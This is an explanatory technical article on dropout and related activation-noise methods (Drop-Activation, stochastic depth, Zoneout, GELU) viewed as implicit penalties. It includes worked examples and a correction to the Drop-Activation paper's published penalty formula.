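# Dropout as a penalty on nonlinearity in neural networks

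## What dropout is and what it means for noise to act as a penalty

Dropout is a method of training a neural network by switching off a random selection of its units at every step. It is usually used to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit chance patterns in its training data and then do worse on new data. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced the method in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), and it soon became a standard tool in image recognition and language modelling.

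Because the switching-off is random, one set of weights gives many different losses on the same training example. Dropout training reduces the average of those losses, which differs from the loss of the network without randomness. The difference acts as a penalty, although the training program doesn't explicitly include one. Much of the theory of dropout concerns what this penalty measures. One candidate is nonlinearity, or roughly how far the network is from a linear function. There is a proof that a close relative of dropout penalises nonlinearity in a network with one hidden layer. Whether ordinary dropout does too is a separate question, and it is confusing because "nonlinear" can mean several things.

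### Layers, activation functions and loss

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation z. It then applies an activation function f and sends f(z) to the next layer. The pre-activations of a whole layer are z = Wh + b, where each row of the matrix W holds one unit's weights, h holds the outputs of the previous layer and b holds the biases. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

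The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, z), so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero. A leaky ReLU instead multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, so with a slope of 0.1, a pre-activation of −2 becomes −0.2. If the activation function is the identity, f(z) = z, the network is linear (up to the biases) however deep it is, because consecutive weight matrices multiply out to a single matrix.

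Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, use a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output unit with no activation function. All six weights equal 1 and all biases equal 0. Both hidden units therefore have the pre-activation x₁ + x₂, and the output is 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂). On the input (2, 1), each hidden unit outputs 3 and the network outputs 6. On (1, −2), both pre-activations are −1 and the network outputs 0. The linear network with the same weights computes 2(x₁ + x₂), so it also outputs 6 on the first input but outputs −2 on the second.

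Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the output ŷ moves away from the target y. Most of the exact results on dropout use the squared loss, (ŷ − y)². If the target for (2, 1) is 5, the small network's loss is 1. Gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The step size depends on a setting called the learning rate.

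A network with many weights can reach a very low training loss by fitting relationships that exist only in the sample. Methods for countering this are called regularisation. The classic method, weight decay, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, so that training favours a large weight only if it reduces the original loss by more than it increases the penalty.

### The dropout procedure

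Dropout works as follows, with q for the probability of dropping a unit.

1. For each training example, and independently for each unit in the chosen layers, set the unit's output to zero with probability q.
2. Divide the outputs of the surviving units by 1 − q.
3. Compute the loss and the gradient for this thinned network, and update the weights, which all thinned networks share.
4. Draw a fresh random selection, called a mask, for the next example.
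5. After training, use the full network, with no randomness and no rescaling.

The division in step 2 keeps the average output at h, since a unit with output h sends on 0 with probability q and h/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q. Dropout thus multiplies h by a random factor with mean 1 and variance q/(1 − q), which is 1 at q = 1/2 and 1/4 at q = 0.2.

If dropout acts on the hidden layer of the small network with q = 1/2, each hidden unit passes on either 0 or 6 for the input (2, 1). The output is 0, 6 or 12, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its average is 6, the same as the full network's output.

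Hinton and colleagues dropped each hidden unit with probability one half. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a standard feedforward network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout, together with a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights, cut this to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped a fifth of the input pixels. *Dropout* (2014), a much fuller study by Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, covered vision, speech, text and genetics.

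Both papers offer two explanations. The first is that, without dropout, a unit may become useful only because particular other units correct its mistakes. This co-adaptation tends to fail on new data. The second is averaging, since a network with n droppable units contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, and the full network approximates their averaged prediction with little computation. To support the co-adaptation explanation, Srivastava and colleagues displayed the features of two small networks trained on digits. Individual units seemed to detect strokes, edges and spots in the network trained with dropout, but did not seem to detect anything meaningful in the other. This evidence rests on visual inspection and does not settle which explanation matters more. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) leaves that question open.

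Papers use different conventions for dropout, and mixing them can make a formula wrong. The original version leaves the surviving units unscaled during training and shrinks the weights afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues note that dividing the surviving units' outputs by the probability of keeping a unit during training is equivalent, given suitable changes to the learning rate and initial weights. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) says this "inverted" form is the one used in practice. The notation is even less consistent. Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping a unit, while Helmbold and Long use q for the probability of dropping it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses p for both, which is correct only at the usual value of one half. From here on, q is the probability that the noise alters a unit.

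Dropout also works with continuous noise. Srivastava and colleagues multiplied each unit's output by a Gaussian random number with the same mean and variance as the dropout factor. Test error on MNIST was 0.95%, against 1.08% with ordinary dropout, and on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 the two were practically equal (12.5% and 12.6%). Gaussian noise almost never removes a unit, so the benefit probably does not depend on removing units. It therefore makes sense to study activation noise, meaning any randomness applied to hidden units, as one family.

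### The averaged loss and the noise in the steps

The programmer adds the weight decay penalty explicitly, but dropout's penalty appears only when we average the loss over the possible masks. In the earlier small network with input (2, 1), target 5 and q = 1/2, the four possible masks on the hidden layer give outputs of 12, 6, 6 and 0, and so losses of 49, 1, 1 and 25. The average loss is 19 and the full network's loss is 1, so averaging over the noise adds 18.

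That difference is the induced penalty:

induced penalty = (training loss averaged over the noise) − (loss of the test-time network)

The test-time network is the network with every random factor replaced by its mean. Each training step follows the gradient for one random mask, so on average the steps follow the gradient of the loss averaged over masks. Training therefore balances the test-time network's loss against the induced penalty, much as it would with a penalty added by hand.

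If we change the outgoing weights of the small network's hidden units from 1 and 1 to 2 and 0, the test-time network still computes the same function. With dropout, however, the output on (2, 1) is now either 0 or 12, the averaged loss is 37, and the induced penalty rises from 18 to 36. Dropout therefore favours the version that uses both hidden units. Since the two versions compute the same function, they are equally nonlinear, so the penalty cannot depend on the function alone.

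Helmbold and Long call the same quantity the "dropout penalty", by analogy with weight decay. They show that, unlike weight decay, it can be negative in networks with hidden layers. The idea that noise can act as a penalty is older than dropout. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, starts from the earlier finding that adding noise to a network's inputs amounts to adding a term to the loss. He shows that, for training purposes, this term can take a form that is never negative and involves only the network's first derivatives.

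Each training step draws a mask and follows the gradient for that mask, not the gradient of the loss averaged over all possible masks. The gradient deviates from its mean differently each time, and these deviations influence where the weights end up, which is called the update-noise effect. Averaging the loss over 32 masks before each step, for instance, reduces this effect without changing the induced penalty. The loss averaged over all possible masks stays the same, while the part of the gradient's variance that comes from the masks falls by a factor of 32. In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues thought it likely that the randomness of training itself prevents overfitting, and they also suggested averaging the noise away to obtain a fixed penalty with some of the same benefit.

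Authors use "implicit" for either the induced penalty or the update-noise effect. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, mean the induced penalty, which they write out in full for a linear network with one hidden layer. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, call the induced penalty "explicit" and the update-noise effect "implicit", and note the clash in a footnote. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, apply the word to both the induced penalty, which does not depend on the learning rate, and a second term that is proportional to the learning rate. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* classifies dropout as a whole as implicit regularisation, on the grounds that it does not directly modify the loss function. A theorem about the "implicit regularisation of dropout" may therefore concern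 either effect, and a result about one does not apply to the other.

### The claim about nonlinearity

In *Drop-Activation*, Liang, Khoo and Yang (2020) studied a variant of dropout that randomly replaces activation functions with the identity instead of zeroing units. For one hidden layer of ReLUs and the squared loss, they proved that this noise induces a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the output of the test-time network and that of the linear network with the same weights. Training therefore favours weights for which the network behaves rather like a linear one on the training inputs. They call this "implicit parameter reduction", since a linear network has fewer effective parameters. If the small network above were linear, its six weights would reduce to two numbers.

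This theorem covers Drop-Activation but not ordinary dropout. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues made an earlier argument about ordinary dropout in *Maxout Networks* (2013). A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so its response consists of linear pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that every thinned network has to predict well, so a unit should give roughly the same output whichever of its inputs are missing, and dropout should therefore encourage large linear regions around the training inputs. The argument is plausible, but it is not a proof. Its conclusion also differs from that of Liang and colleagues, because a unit can stay on one linear piece under all the noise while its output is far from its pre-activation.

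The small network is a reason to be cautious about equating the Drop-Activation penalty with the ordinary dropout penalty. At the input (2, 1), both pre-activations are positive, so each ReLU acts as the identity. Replacing it with the identity changes nothing, so the Drop-Activation penalty is zero, while the ordinary dropout penalty computed above is 18.

Separate names help distinguish the quantities called "nonlinearity". For example, if a unit has one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias b, applying dropout with q = 1/2 to the input changes it to 0 or 2.

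The *identity gap* of a unit is the difference between its output and its pre-activation. A ReLU with a pre-activation of −0.5 outputs 0, so its identity gap is 0.5. For a whole network, the identity gap is the difference between its output and that of the linear network with the same weights.

The *inference gap*, a term from *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2016), is the difference between the average output over the noise and the output of the test-time network. For the same ReLU, the noise moves the pre-activation to −1.5 or 0.5, so the output is 0 or 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The test-time output is 0, so the inference gap is 0.25.

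*Curvature* is the rate at which a function's slope changes, measured by its second derivatives. A linear function has zero curvature, no matter how steep it is. A unit that squares its pre-activation has a curvature of 2 everywhere, while a ReLU has zero curvature everywhere except at its kink, where the second derivative does not exist.

| Unit | Pre-activation without noise | Identity gap | Inference gap | Curvature |
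|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, b = 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, b = −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ReLU, b = −3 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| f(z) = 5z, b = 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| f(z) = z², b = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The unit that computes 5z is linear, yet it has the largest identity gap in the table. The squaring unit has no identity gap at this point because 1² = 1. The ReLU with b = −3 has an identity gap of 2, even though it outputs zero whatever the noise does and is therefore linear over the range the noise covers. The ReLU with b = −1.5 has an inference gap despite having zero curvature. Curvature describes the function at a single point, whereas dropout at q = 1/2 either deletes an input or doubles it, and a change that large can move a unit across its kink.

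## What averaging over the noise adds to the loss

For the squared loss, the induced penalty has an exact formula that holds for any network and any noise. Suppose the test-time network outputs F on a training example with target y. With noise, the output becomes a random number N with average F + g, where g is the inference gap. The average squared distance between a random number and a fixed target equals the variance of the number plus the squared distance from its average to the target, so

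averaged loss = Var(N) + (F + g − y)²

Expanding the square gives (F − y)² + 2(F − y)g + g². The part (F − y)² is the loss of the test-time network, and subtracting it leaves

induced penalty = Var(N) + 2(F − y)g + g²

Helmbold and Long derive the same result in a slightly different form, combining Var(N) and g² into the average squared deviation of N from F. The induced penalty for a whole training set is the average of this quantity over the examples.

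### The variance, the cross term and the squared gap

The variance measures how widely the noise scatters the output around its average. In the earlier network with two hidden ReLUs, dropout on the hidden layer left the average output unchanged, so g = 0 and the variance is the whole penalty of 18.

The squared gap g² measures how far the noise shifts the average output, and like the variance it can't be negative. The cross term 2(F − y)g can be negative, because its sign depends on whether F is above or below the target. If F is too low and the noise raises the average output, the noise moves the prediction towards the target on average, and the cross term lowers the penalty.

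In a linear network g is zero, even if dropout acts on every layer. The output of such a network is a sum over paths from the inputs to the output (plus similar paths that start at the biases). Each path contributes an input times the weights along the way, and dropout multiplies this by one random factor for every unit on the path. The factors are independent and have mean 1, so their product also has mean 1. The output still has variance. Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, write out the resulting penalty for linear networks of any depth. Helmbold and Long point out that ReLU networks whose inputs, weights and biases are all positive behave the same way, because no pre-activation can fall below zero.

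A single ReLU is enough to produce a nonzero gap. Suppose it has inputs 1 and −1, two weights of 1 and no bias, and we apply dropout to the inputs with q = 1/2. The first input becomes 0 or 2 and the second becomes 0 or −2, so the pre-activation is 2, 0, 0 or −2 with equal probability. The unit outputs 2 in one case out of four and 0 in the others, so its average output is 0.5. The test-time output is 0, so g = 0.5. The average of the squared output is 1, so the variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The penalty is 0.75 − y + 0.25, or 1 − y.

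| Case | Variance | Cross term | Squared gap | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden ReLUs, input (2, 1), target 5, dropout on the hidden layer | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| One ReLU, inputs 1 and −1, target 0, dropout on the inputs | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The same ReLU, target 1 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.25 | 0 |

For targets above 1, the penalty on the single ReLU is negative. Helmbold and Long use a similar case, with the input (1, −2) and two hidden units, to prove that the dropout penalty can depend on the targets. The weight decay penalty never depends on them, and neither does the dropout penalty in logistic regression. When g is zero, the target cancels and we can compute the penalty from the inputs and weights alone.

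The terms containing g are only loosely a penalty on nonlinearity. They vanish in a linear network, but also in many nonlinear ones, such as a network whose ReLUs all stay on the same side of their kinks under every mask. The cross term can also be negative, so a larger gap sometimes lowers the averaged loss.

### Noise on the last hidden layer

If the noise acts only on the last hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of the noisy activations. The gap is then zero, however nonlinear the earlier layers are, and the penalty is just the variance.

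Suppose unit j outputs a_j with probability 1 − q and b_j with probability q, independently of the other units, and let w_j be the vector of its outgoing weights. In the test-time network the unit outputs the mean, (1 − q)a_j + q b_j. The noisy output differs from this mean by q(a_j − b_j) in the first case and by −(1 − q)(a_j − b_j) in the second. The average squared deviation is therefore

(1 − q) q² (a_j − b_j)² + q (1 − q)² (a_j − b_j)² = q(1 − q)(a_j − b_j)²

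The outgoing weights multiply this by |w_j|², the sum of their squares. Because the units vary independently, their variances add up:

induced penalty = q(1 − q) Σ_j |w_j|² (a_j − b_j)²

So the noise penalises the distance between a unit's output and the alternative that randomly replaces it, and the meaning of that distance depends on the alternative. In Drop-Activation, the alternative to a ReLU's output is its pre-activation, so the distance is the unit's identity gap.

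In ordinary dropout, a unit with output h_j sends on h_j/(1 − q) or zero. Putting these values into the formula gives

induced penalty = q/(1 − q) Σ_j |w_j|² h_j²

The factor q/(1 − q) is the variance of dropout's random multiplier, and it reaches 9 at q = 0.9. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, derive this penalty for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Zhang and Xu show that it is also exact for networks of any depth when dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. Neither derivation uses a special property of the ReLU. If dropout acts on earlier layers too, the last layer still adds this term, but with h_j² averaged over the earlier noise. The earlier noise also has effects of its own and can create a gap.

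### A penalty on size

If a single hidden unit has output h = 2 and outgoing weight w = 1, with q = 1/2 and a target of 2, the test-time network has a loss of 0. With dropout the output is either 4 or 0. Both miss the target by 2, so the average loss is 4 and the penalty is 4 − 0 = 4. The formula gives the same penalty, 1 × 1² × 2² = 4.

The penalty on the last hidden layer depends on the size of each unit's output, not on whether the unit is linear. A ReLU with a pre-activation of 2, a linear unit with the same pre-activation and a squaring unit with a pre-activation of −√2 all output 2, so each has a penalty of 4. A ReLU with a pre-activation of −2 outputs zero, so its penalty is zero even though its identity gap is 2.

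This type of penalty is never larger for a ReLU network than for the one-hidden-layer linear network with the same weights, because max(0, z) is never further from zero than z. Comparing the formulas of Arora and colleagues and Mianjy and colleagues shows that the ReLU penalty is on average exactly half the linear one when the inputs are symmetric around zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. The formula therefore can't be read as a penalty on nonlinearity. A smaller penalty doesn't mean that training will favour the ReLU network, since the two networks compute different functions and may fit the data differently.

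"Size" here means the size of a unit's contribution to the output, w_j h_j, which can be small even if some weights are large. If we double a ReLU's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, its contribution and the dropout penalty stay the same, but the weight decay penalty generally changes. Helmbold and Long prove a similar result for dropout on all layers, where scaling one layer's weights up and another's down by the same factor, with matching changes to the biases, leaves the dropout penalty unchanged.

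As in the earlier two-unit network, the penalty is smaller when units contribute more equally to the output. If k units each contribute F/k to an output of F, the sum of squared contributions falls to F²/k. Arora and colleagues define co-adaptation as a few units dominating the output, and take this result as a precise sense in which dropout discourages it. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 4s from 7s in MNIST and found that higher dropout rates led to more equal contributions. Training without dropout also favoured equal contributions to some extent.

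Helmbold and Long reach the opposite conclusion from Arora and colleagues about co-adaptation. They prove that dropout can require negative weights even when the target increases with the inputs, and they regard this as a form of co-adaptation. The two results are compatible because they concern different noise and different definitions of co-adaptation. Arora and colleagues drop only hidden units, while Helmbold and Long also drop inputs and use the negative weights to reduce the variance from the missing inputs.

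Because the penalty shrinks as more units contribute to the output, it may matter less in very wide networks. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of n units' contributions, and lets n grow without limit. The strength of the penalty in this limit depends on 1/(n(1 − q)), the reciprocal of the expected number of units kept at each step, which falls to zero at any fixed q below 1. The penalty persists only if the number of active units stays bounded as the network grows and the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, which Chizat and colleagues consider impractical. Their proof assumes smooth, bounded units, so it doesn't directly cover ReLUs, and real networks have a finite width. Still, the result suggests that an exact formula for the penalty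 may not capture most of what dropout does at scale.

A small penalty can limit overfitting without making the network more linear. Arora and colleagues bound how well networks with a given penalty can fit random labels, a standard measure of their capacity to overfit. For a fixed width, the bound tightens as the penalty shrinks or the number of training examples grows. The proof assumes that the ReLU keeps at least some fixed fraction of a unit's average squared pre-activation, whatever the unit's weights are. Arora and colleagues also give an example in which the penalty stays small while the weights grow without limit, so the penalty doesn't work by keeping weights small.

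### Training on the formula instead of the noise

If dropout helps because of the penalty it induces, adding the penalty formula to the loss and leaving out the noise should work about as well. Zhang and Xu tested this on networks with 1,000 hidden units, trained on the first 1,000 images of MNIST with a small learning rate to limit the update-noise effect. Across a range of dropout rates, the networks trained with dropout and those trained with the formula had similar test accuracy, above 88%, while a network trained with neither reached 79%. The two methods also ended with almost the same values of the ordinary loss and of the penalty. In this small setting, the penalty seems to account for nearly all of dropout's benefit.

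In *Explicit Dropout*, Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) tried a similar replacement in a seven-layer image transformer on CIFAR-10, with q = 0.2. Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, alternate feed-forward layers with attention layers, which let each part of the input draw on information from the others. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each part, then compares queries with keys to set how much weight each value gets.

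In the feed-forward layers, the formula of Arora and colleagues gave 86.0% accuracy, against 85.1% for ordinary dropout, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. In the attention layers, the same formula gave only 61% accuracy when applied to queries, 47% for keys and 59% for values. The poor results for queries and keys are unsurprising, because noise in them passes through a product and a nonlinear normalisation, while the derivation allows only a weighted sum. The comparison itself may also be flawed, because Agrawal and colleagues print the factor as the square root of q/(1 − q), which would make the penalty twice as strong as it should be at q = 0.2.

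They also designed separate penalties for attention, which gave between 83.9% and 86.4%. Each penalises the difference between a layer's noisy and noise-free results, with an adjustable strength. These results show that such penalties can usefully replace dropout, but not that dropout induces them. The exact formula doesn't apply to the feed-forward layers either, because more layers follow them and classifiers usually train on a loss other than the squared loss. For general losses, Wei and colleagues derive an approximation from second derivatives.

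### Stochastic depth, Zoneout and GELU

The two-alternatives formula also helps compare dropout with other methods that use random choices, though in practice it is exact for few of them.

*Stochastic depth* randomly skips whole blocks of layers in residual networks, where each block computes a function f of its input H and adds the result to H. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, skip each block with a probability that rises steadily from near zero in the first block to one half in the last. After training they use every block, but multiply f by the probability of keeping that block. On CIFAR-10 the test error of a 110-layer network fell from 6.41% to 5.25%, but on the larger benchmark ImageNet the error was slightly higher with skipping (21.98%) than without it (21.78%).

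The block outputs either H + f(H) or H, which differ by f(H). If a linear output layer with weights W followed directly, the penalty for the squared loss would be exactly q(1 − q)|W f(H)|². One random choice governs the whole block, so the contributions are summed before they are squared. The penalty is on the block's distance from the identity, which can be large even if the block is linear, as with the unit that computes 5z.

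In Huang and colleagues' networks, the formula is only approximate, even for the last block, because a ReLU follows each addition. Suppose H = 1, f(H) = −3 and q = 1/2. Keeping the block gives max(0, 1 − 3) = 0 and skipping it gives 1, so the average is 0.5, but the test-time block outputs max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 0.

Hayou and Ayed (2021), in *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth*, analyse a version without that ReLU, using an approximation based on first and second derivatives. For the squared loss, each block adds q(1 − q) times the squared change in the network's output that removing the block would cause, estimated from the slope. This has the same form as the two-alternatives formula. To get this result, they drop a term involving the network's curvature, on the grounds that it can have either sign and appeared less important in earlier experiments.

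*Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) reports that networks trained with stochastic depth also tolerate skipped layers after deployment. A penalty on the difference between keeping and skipping a block would have this effect, but this result is weak evidence for the formula because the networks were trained to make predictions with layers missing.

*Zoneout* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and update a hidden state at each step. Each unit keeps its previous value with probability q instead of updating it. The unit's two possible values therefore differ by the change from one step to the next, so the formula suggests a penalty on rapid change. A unit with a large but constant value would receive no penalty, whereas under dropout it would receive a large one. The formula is exact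 if the noise is applied only at the final step, the output is linear and the loss is squared. In ordinary use it is an analogy, because the noisy state feeds into all the later steps.

On a benchmark of predicting text character by character, Zoneout reduced the test error of an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, from 1.356 to 1.252 bits per character, compared with 1.286 for the best dropout variant tested. Zoneout also creates direct connections between time steps, which might help by themselves. To test this, Krueger and colleagues drew one mask before training and used it for all examples, which kept the connections but removed the noise. This network did worse than the unmodified LSTM on both training and validation data, so the benefit depends on drawing new masks. Since a fixed mask removes both the induced penalty and the mask noise in the gradient steps, the experiment can't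 show which of the two is responsible.

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) motivates the GELU activation function with a random choice. A unit with pre-activation z outputs z with probability Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random number is at most z, and otherwise outputs zero. GELU is the mean of this output, zΦ(z), which is about 0.84 at z = 1 and −0.16 at z = −1. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) describes the same unit as one that outputs z only when z exceeds a random threshold. ReLU is the special case in which the threshold is always zero.

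If the random version acts on the last hidden layer, the two-alternatives formula applies exactly, with q = 1 − Φ(z_j) for unit j. The penalty is the sum of Φ(z_j)(1 − Φ(z_j)) z_j² |w_j|² over the units. A unit with |w_j| = 1 contributes 0.13 at z_j = 1 or −1, but only about 0.01 at z_j = 3 or −3, because the choice is then almost certain. Dropout would penalise an output of 3 nine times as much as an output of 1. A network that uses GELU in the usual way has no randomness in its activation functions, so they add no penalty.

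Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained competitive networks for digit and speech recognition in which the random choice between zero and the identity was the only source of nonlinearity. Both options are linear functions of z, but their mean is nonlinear because the probability of choosing each one depends on z. With a fixed probability, the mean would be a constant multiple of z.

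## Drop-Activation: randomly replacing the activation function with the identity

Liang and colleagues introduced Drop-Activation in 2018 and published the journal version in 2021. Their theorem is the main support for the claim that activation noise penalises nonlinearity. But the last steps of its proof contain an algebraic error, and the corrected penalty depends on the nonlinearity of individual units, not of the whole network.

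### The method and the published theorem

In each training step, every ReLU in the chosen layers becomes the identity with probability q, independently of the others. This changes nothing if the pre-activation is positive. If it is a negative number z, the unit outputs z with probability q and 0 otherwise, which averages to qz. The test-time network therefore uses a leaky ReLU with slope q for negative inputs. At q = 0.05, a pre-activation of −2 gives an output of −2 or 0 during training and −0.1 at test time.

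A unit is active on a training example if its pre-activation is positive, and inactive if it is negative. Drop-Activation adds noise only to inactive units, whereas ordinary dropout in a ReLU layer adds noise only to active ones, since an inactive unit outputs zero whether or not it is dropped.

Liang and colleagues expected the method to reduce overfitting because one set of weights has to work for many different mixtures of ReLUs and identities. To find the induced penalty, they averaged the squared loss over the noise for a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Suppose the test-time network outputs F on a training example, and the linear network with the same weights outputs L. Their Property 1 is then

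published penalty = q/(1 − q) |L − F|²

where |L − F|² is the sum of the squared differences over all outputs. Their own notation has (1 − p)/p as the factor, because their p is the probability of keeping the ReLU.

According to this formula, the noise penalises the squared identity gap of the whole network. Liang and colleagues infer that this implicitly reduces the number of parameters, and the reduction could be large. A network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs has 794,000 weights, but if it were linear, they would reduce to a single matrix with 7,840 entries. A network that is only close to linear still depends on all its weights, however, and Liang and colleagues don't estimate how many effective parameters remain for a given penalty size.

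### The error in the proof

Because the noise acts on the last hidden layer, the induced penalty is just the variance of the output. An inactive unit with outgoing weights w_j switches between 0 and its pre-activation z_j, so the two-alternatives formula gives

corrected penalty = q(1 − q) Σ_j |w_j|² z_j²

where the sum runs over the inactive units.

The published proof reaches the same expression in matrix notation. Liang and colleagues correctly find that the covariance matrix of the random choices is zero off the diagonal, because the choices are independent. In the next line, however, they replace the sum of squares with the square of a sum:

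q(1 − q) |Σ_j w_j z_j|²

With one output and two inactive units, the sum of squares is w₁²z₁² + w₂²z₂², but the square of the sum also contains the cross term 2w₁w₂z₁z₂. That term would belong in the variance only if the noise in the two units were correlated. In matrix terms, the slip is replacing a diagonal matrix of pre-activations with a vector of them.

The remaining step is correct. Each inactive unit contributes w_j z_j to L and q w_j z_j to F, so the square of the sum of w_j z_j over the inactive units equals |L − F|²/(1 − q)². Substituting this gives Property 1. Liang and colleagues kept the same steps in their manuscript of the journal version.

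A network with two hidden units and one output is enough to check the correction. Suppose q = 0.05 and both pre-activations are −1.

| Outgoing weights | L | F | Published penalty | Corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −2 | −0.1 | 0.19 | 0.095 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |

With weights 1 and −1, the noisy output is −1 if only the first ReLU becomes the identity and 1 if only the second does. Each case has probability 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and otherwise the output is 0, so the variance is 2 × 0.0475 = 0.095. The published formula gives zero because the two units' contributions cancel in both L and F, but they don't cancel when the noise changes only one of them.

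Property 1 does hold in special cases, such as when at most one unit is inactive. It also holds on average if the outgoing weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, because the cross terms then average to zero. The weights usually meet this condition before training but may not afterward.

The published formula is also exact for a different method, in which a single random draw decides whether all the ReLUs in the layer become identities or none do. Their contributions then add up before they are squared, as they do for a skipped block in stochastic depth.

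Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, derive the same variance for a single unit that switches at random between any two activation functions. They warn that this doesn't bound the variance of a whole network, because later layers can amplify, dampen or combine the noise.

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues also compared separate draws for each unit with one draw per layer. Their image classifier switched between ReLU and SiLU, a smooth function that multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1, which rises with z. On CIFAR-10, it reached 94.68% accuracy with a draw for each unit and 93.04% with a draw for each layer. Neither function is the identity, so this isn't a test of Drop-Activation, but it suggests that the choice between per-unit and per-layer draws matters in practice.

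### What the corrected penalty measures

In the test-time network, an inactive unit outputs q z_j, so its identity gap is (1 − q)|z_j|. An active unit has no identity gap. The corrected penalty can therefore be written as

corrected penalty = q/(1 − q) Σ_j |w_j|² (identity gap of unit j)²

This is still a penalty on nonlinearity, but it treats each unit separately. The units' gaps can cancel or reinforce each other, so the network's identity gap depends on how they combine.

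If the units' deviations from the identity reinforce each other, a large network can be far from linear and still have almost no penalty. Suppose a layer has d units, each with pre-activation −1 and outgoing weight 1/d. The linear network outputs −1 and the test-time network outputs −q, so at q = 0.05 the network's identity gap is 0.95. This gap and the published penalty of 0.0475 are the same for any d, but the corrected penalty is 0.0475/d, which is less than 0.00005 for 1,000 units. Ordinary dropout's penalty on size shrinks in the same way when many units contribute equally to the output.

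A weaker version of the published claim survives. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of m terms is at most m times the sum of their squares. If m units are inactive on a training example, then

|L − F|² ≤ m (1 − q)/q × corrected penalty

If the penalty on an example is zero, the network's output there must equal that of the linear network. A small penalty guarantees much less. At q = 0.05, the squared identity gap is at most 19m times the penalty, so with 1,000 inactive units, a penalty of 0.01 guarantees only that the gap is at most about 14. The bound is exact for the two units with outgoing weights of 1 and 1, where the squared gap is 1.9² = 3.61 and the bound is 19 × 2 × 0.095 = 3.61.

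Training can also reduce the penalty without making the network more linear relative to the size of its output. Halving all the outgoing weights divides the penalty by four, but it also halves L and F, so the gap between them remains the same fraction of the output. Training can instead raise the pre-activations of inactive units towards or above zero, which does bring those units closer to the identity. The formula alone doesn't determine which happens, because that also depends on how each change affects the fit to the data. In either case, the penalty constrains the network only at the training inputs.

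The corrected formula also shows why the result doesn't carry over to ordinary dropout. On the last hidden layer, dropout's penalty comes entirely from the active units and Drop-Activation's from the inactive ones. If we raise all the biases until every unit is active on every training example, the layer is linear on the training data and the Drop-Activation penalty falls to zero. The dropout penalty rises, because no unit's output has decreased. If we lower the biases until every unit is inactive, the dropout penalty falls to zero and the Drop-Activation penalty grows.

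### Experiments on image recognition

To choose q, Liang and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones on CIFAR-10. They held back a tenth of the training images for validation, tried values of q from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.05, and averaged the results of 20 networks for each value. The validation error was lowest at q = 0.05, which they then used in all their experiments. Since this is the smallest nonzero value they tried, the best value may be lower. Liang and colleagues note that the induced penalty is not large at this setting. Its factor q(1 − q) is 0.0475, compared with 0.24 at q = 0.4.

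They illustrated the supposed effect on linearity with a regression task. They sampled 20 points from x sin x, added Gaussian noise to the outputs, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000, 800 and 200 units. They did the same for a piecewise constant function. In both cases, the ordinary ReLU network fitted the training points closely but made large errors between them. The Drop-Activation network fitted the training points less well, but its curve was smoother and closer to the true function overall.

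The regression results are plots of the fitted curves, without a measurement of the identity gap. One would hope for a smoother curve from almost any method that reduces overfitting. The function x sin x is also far from linear over the range used, so a network that was nearly linear there would have fitted it badly. The noise removed at most some of the unnecessary bends in the fitted curve.

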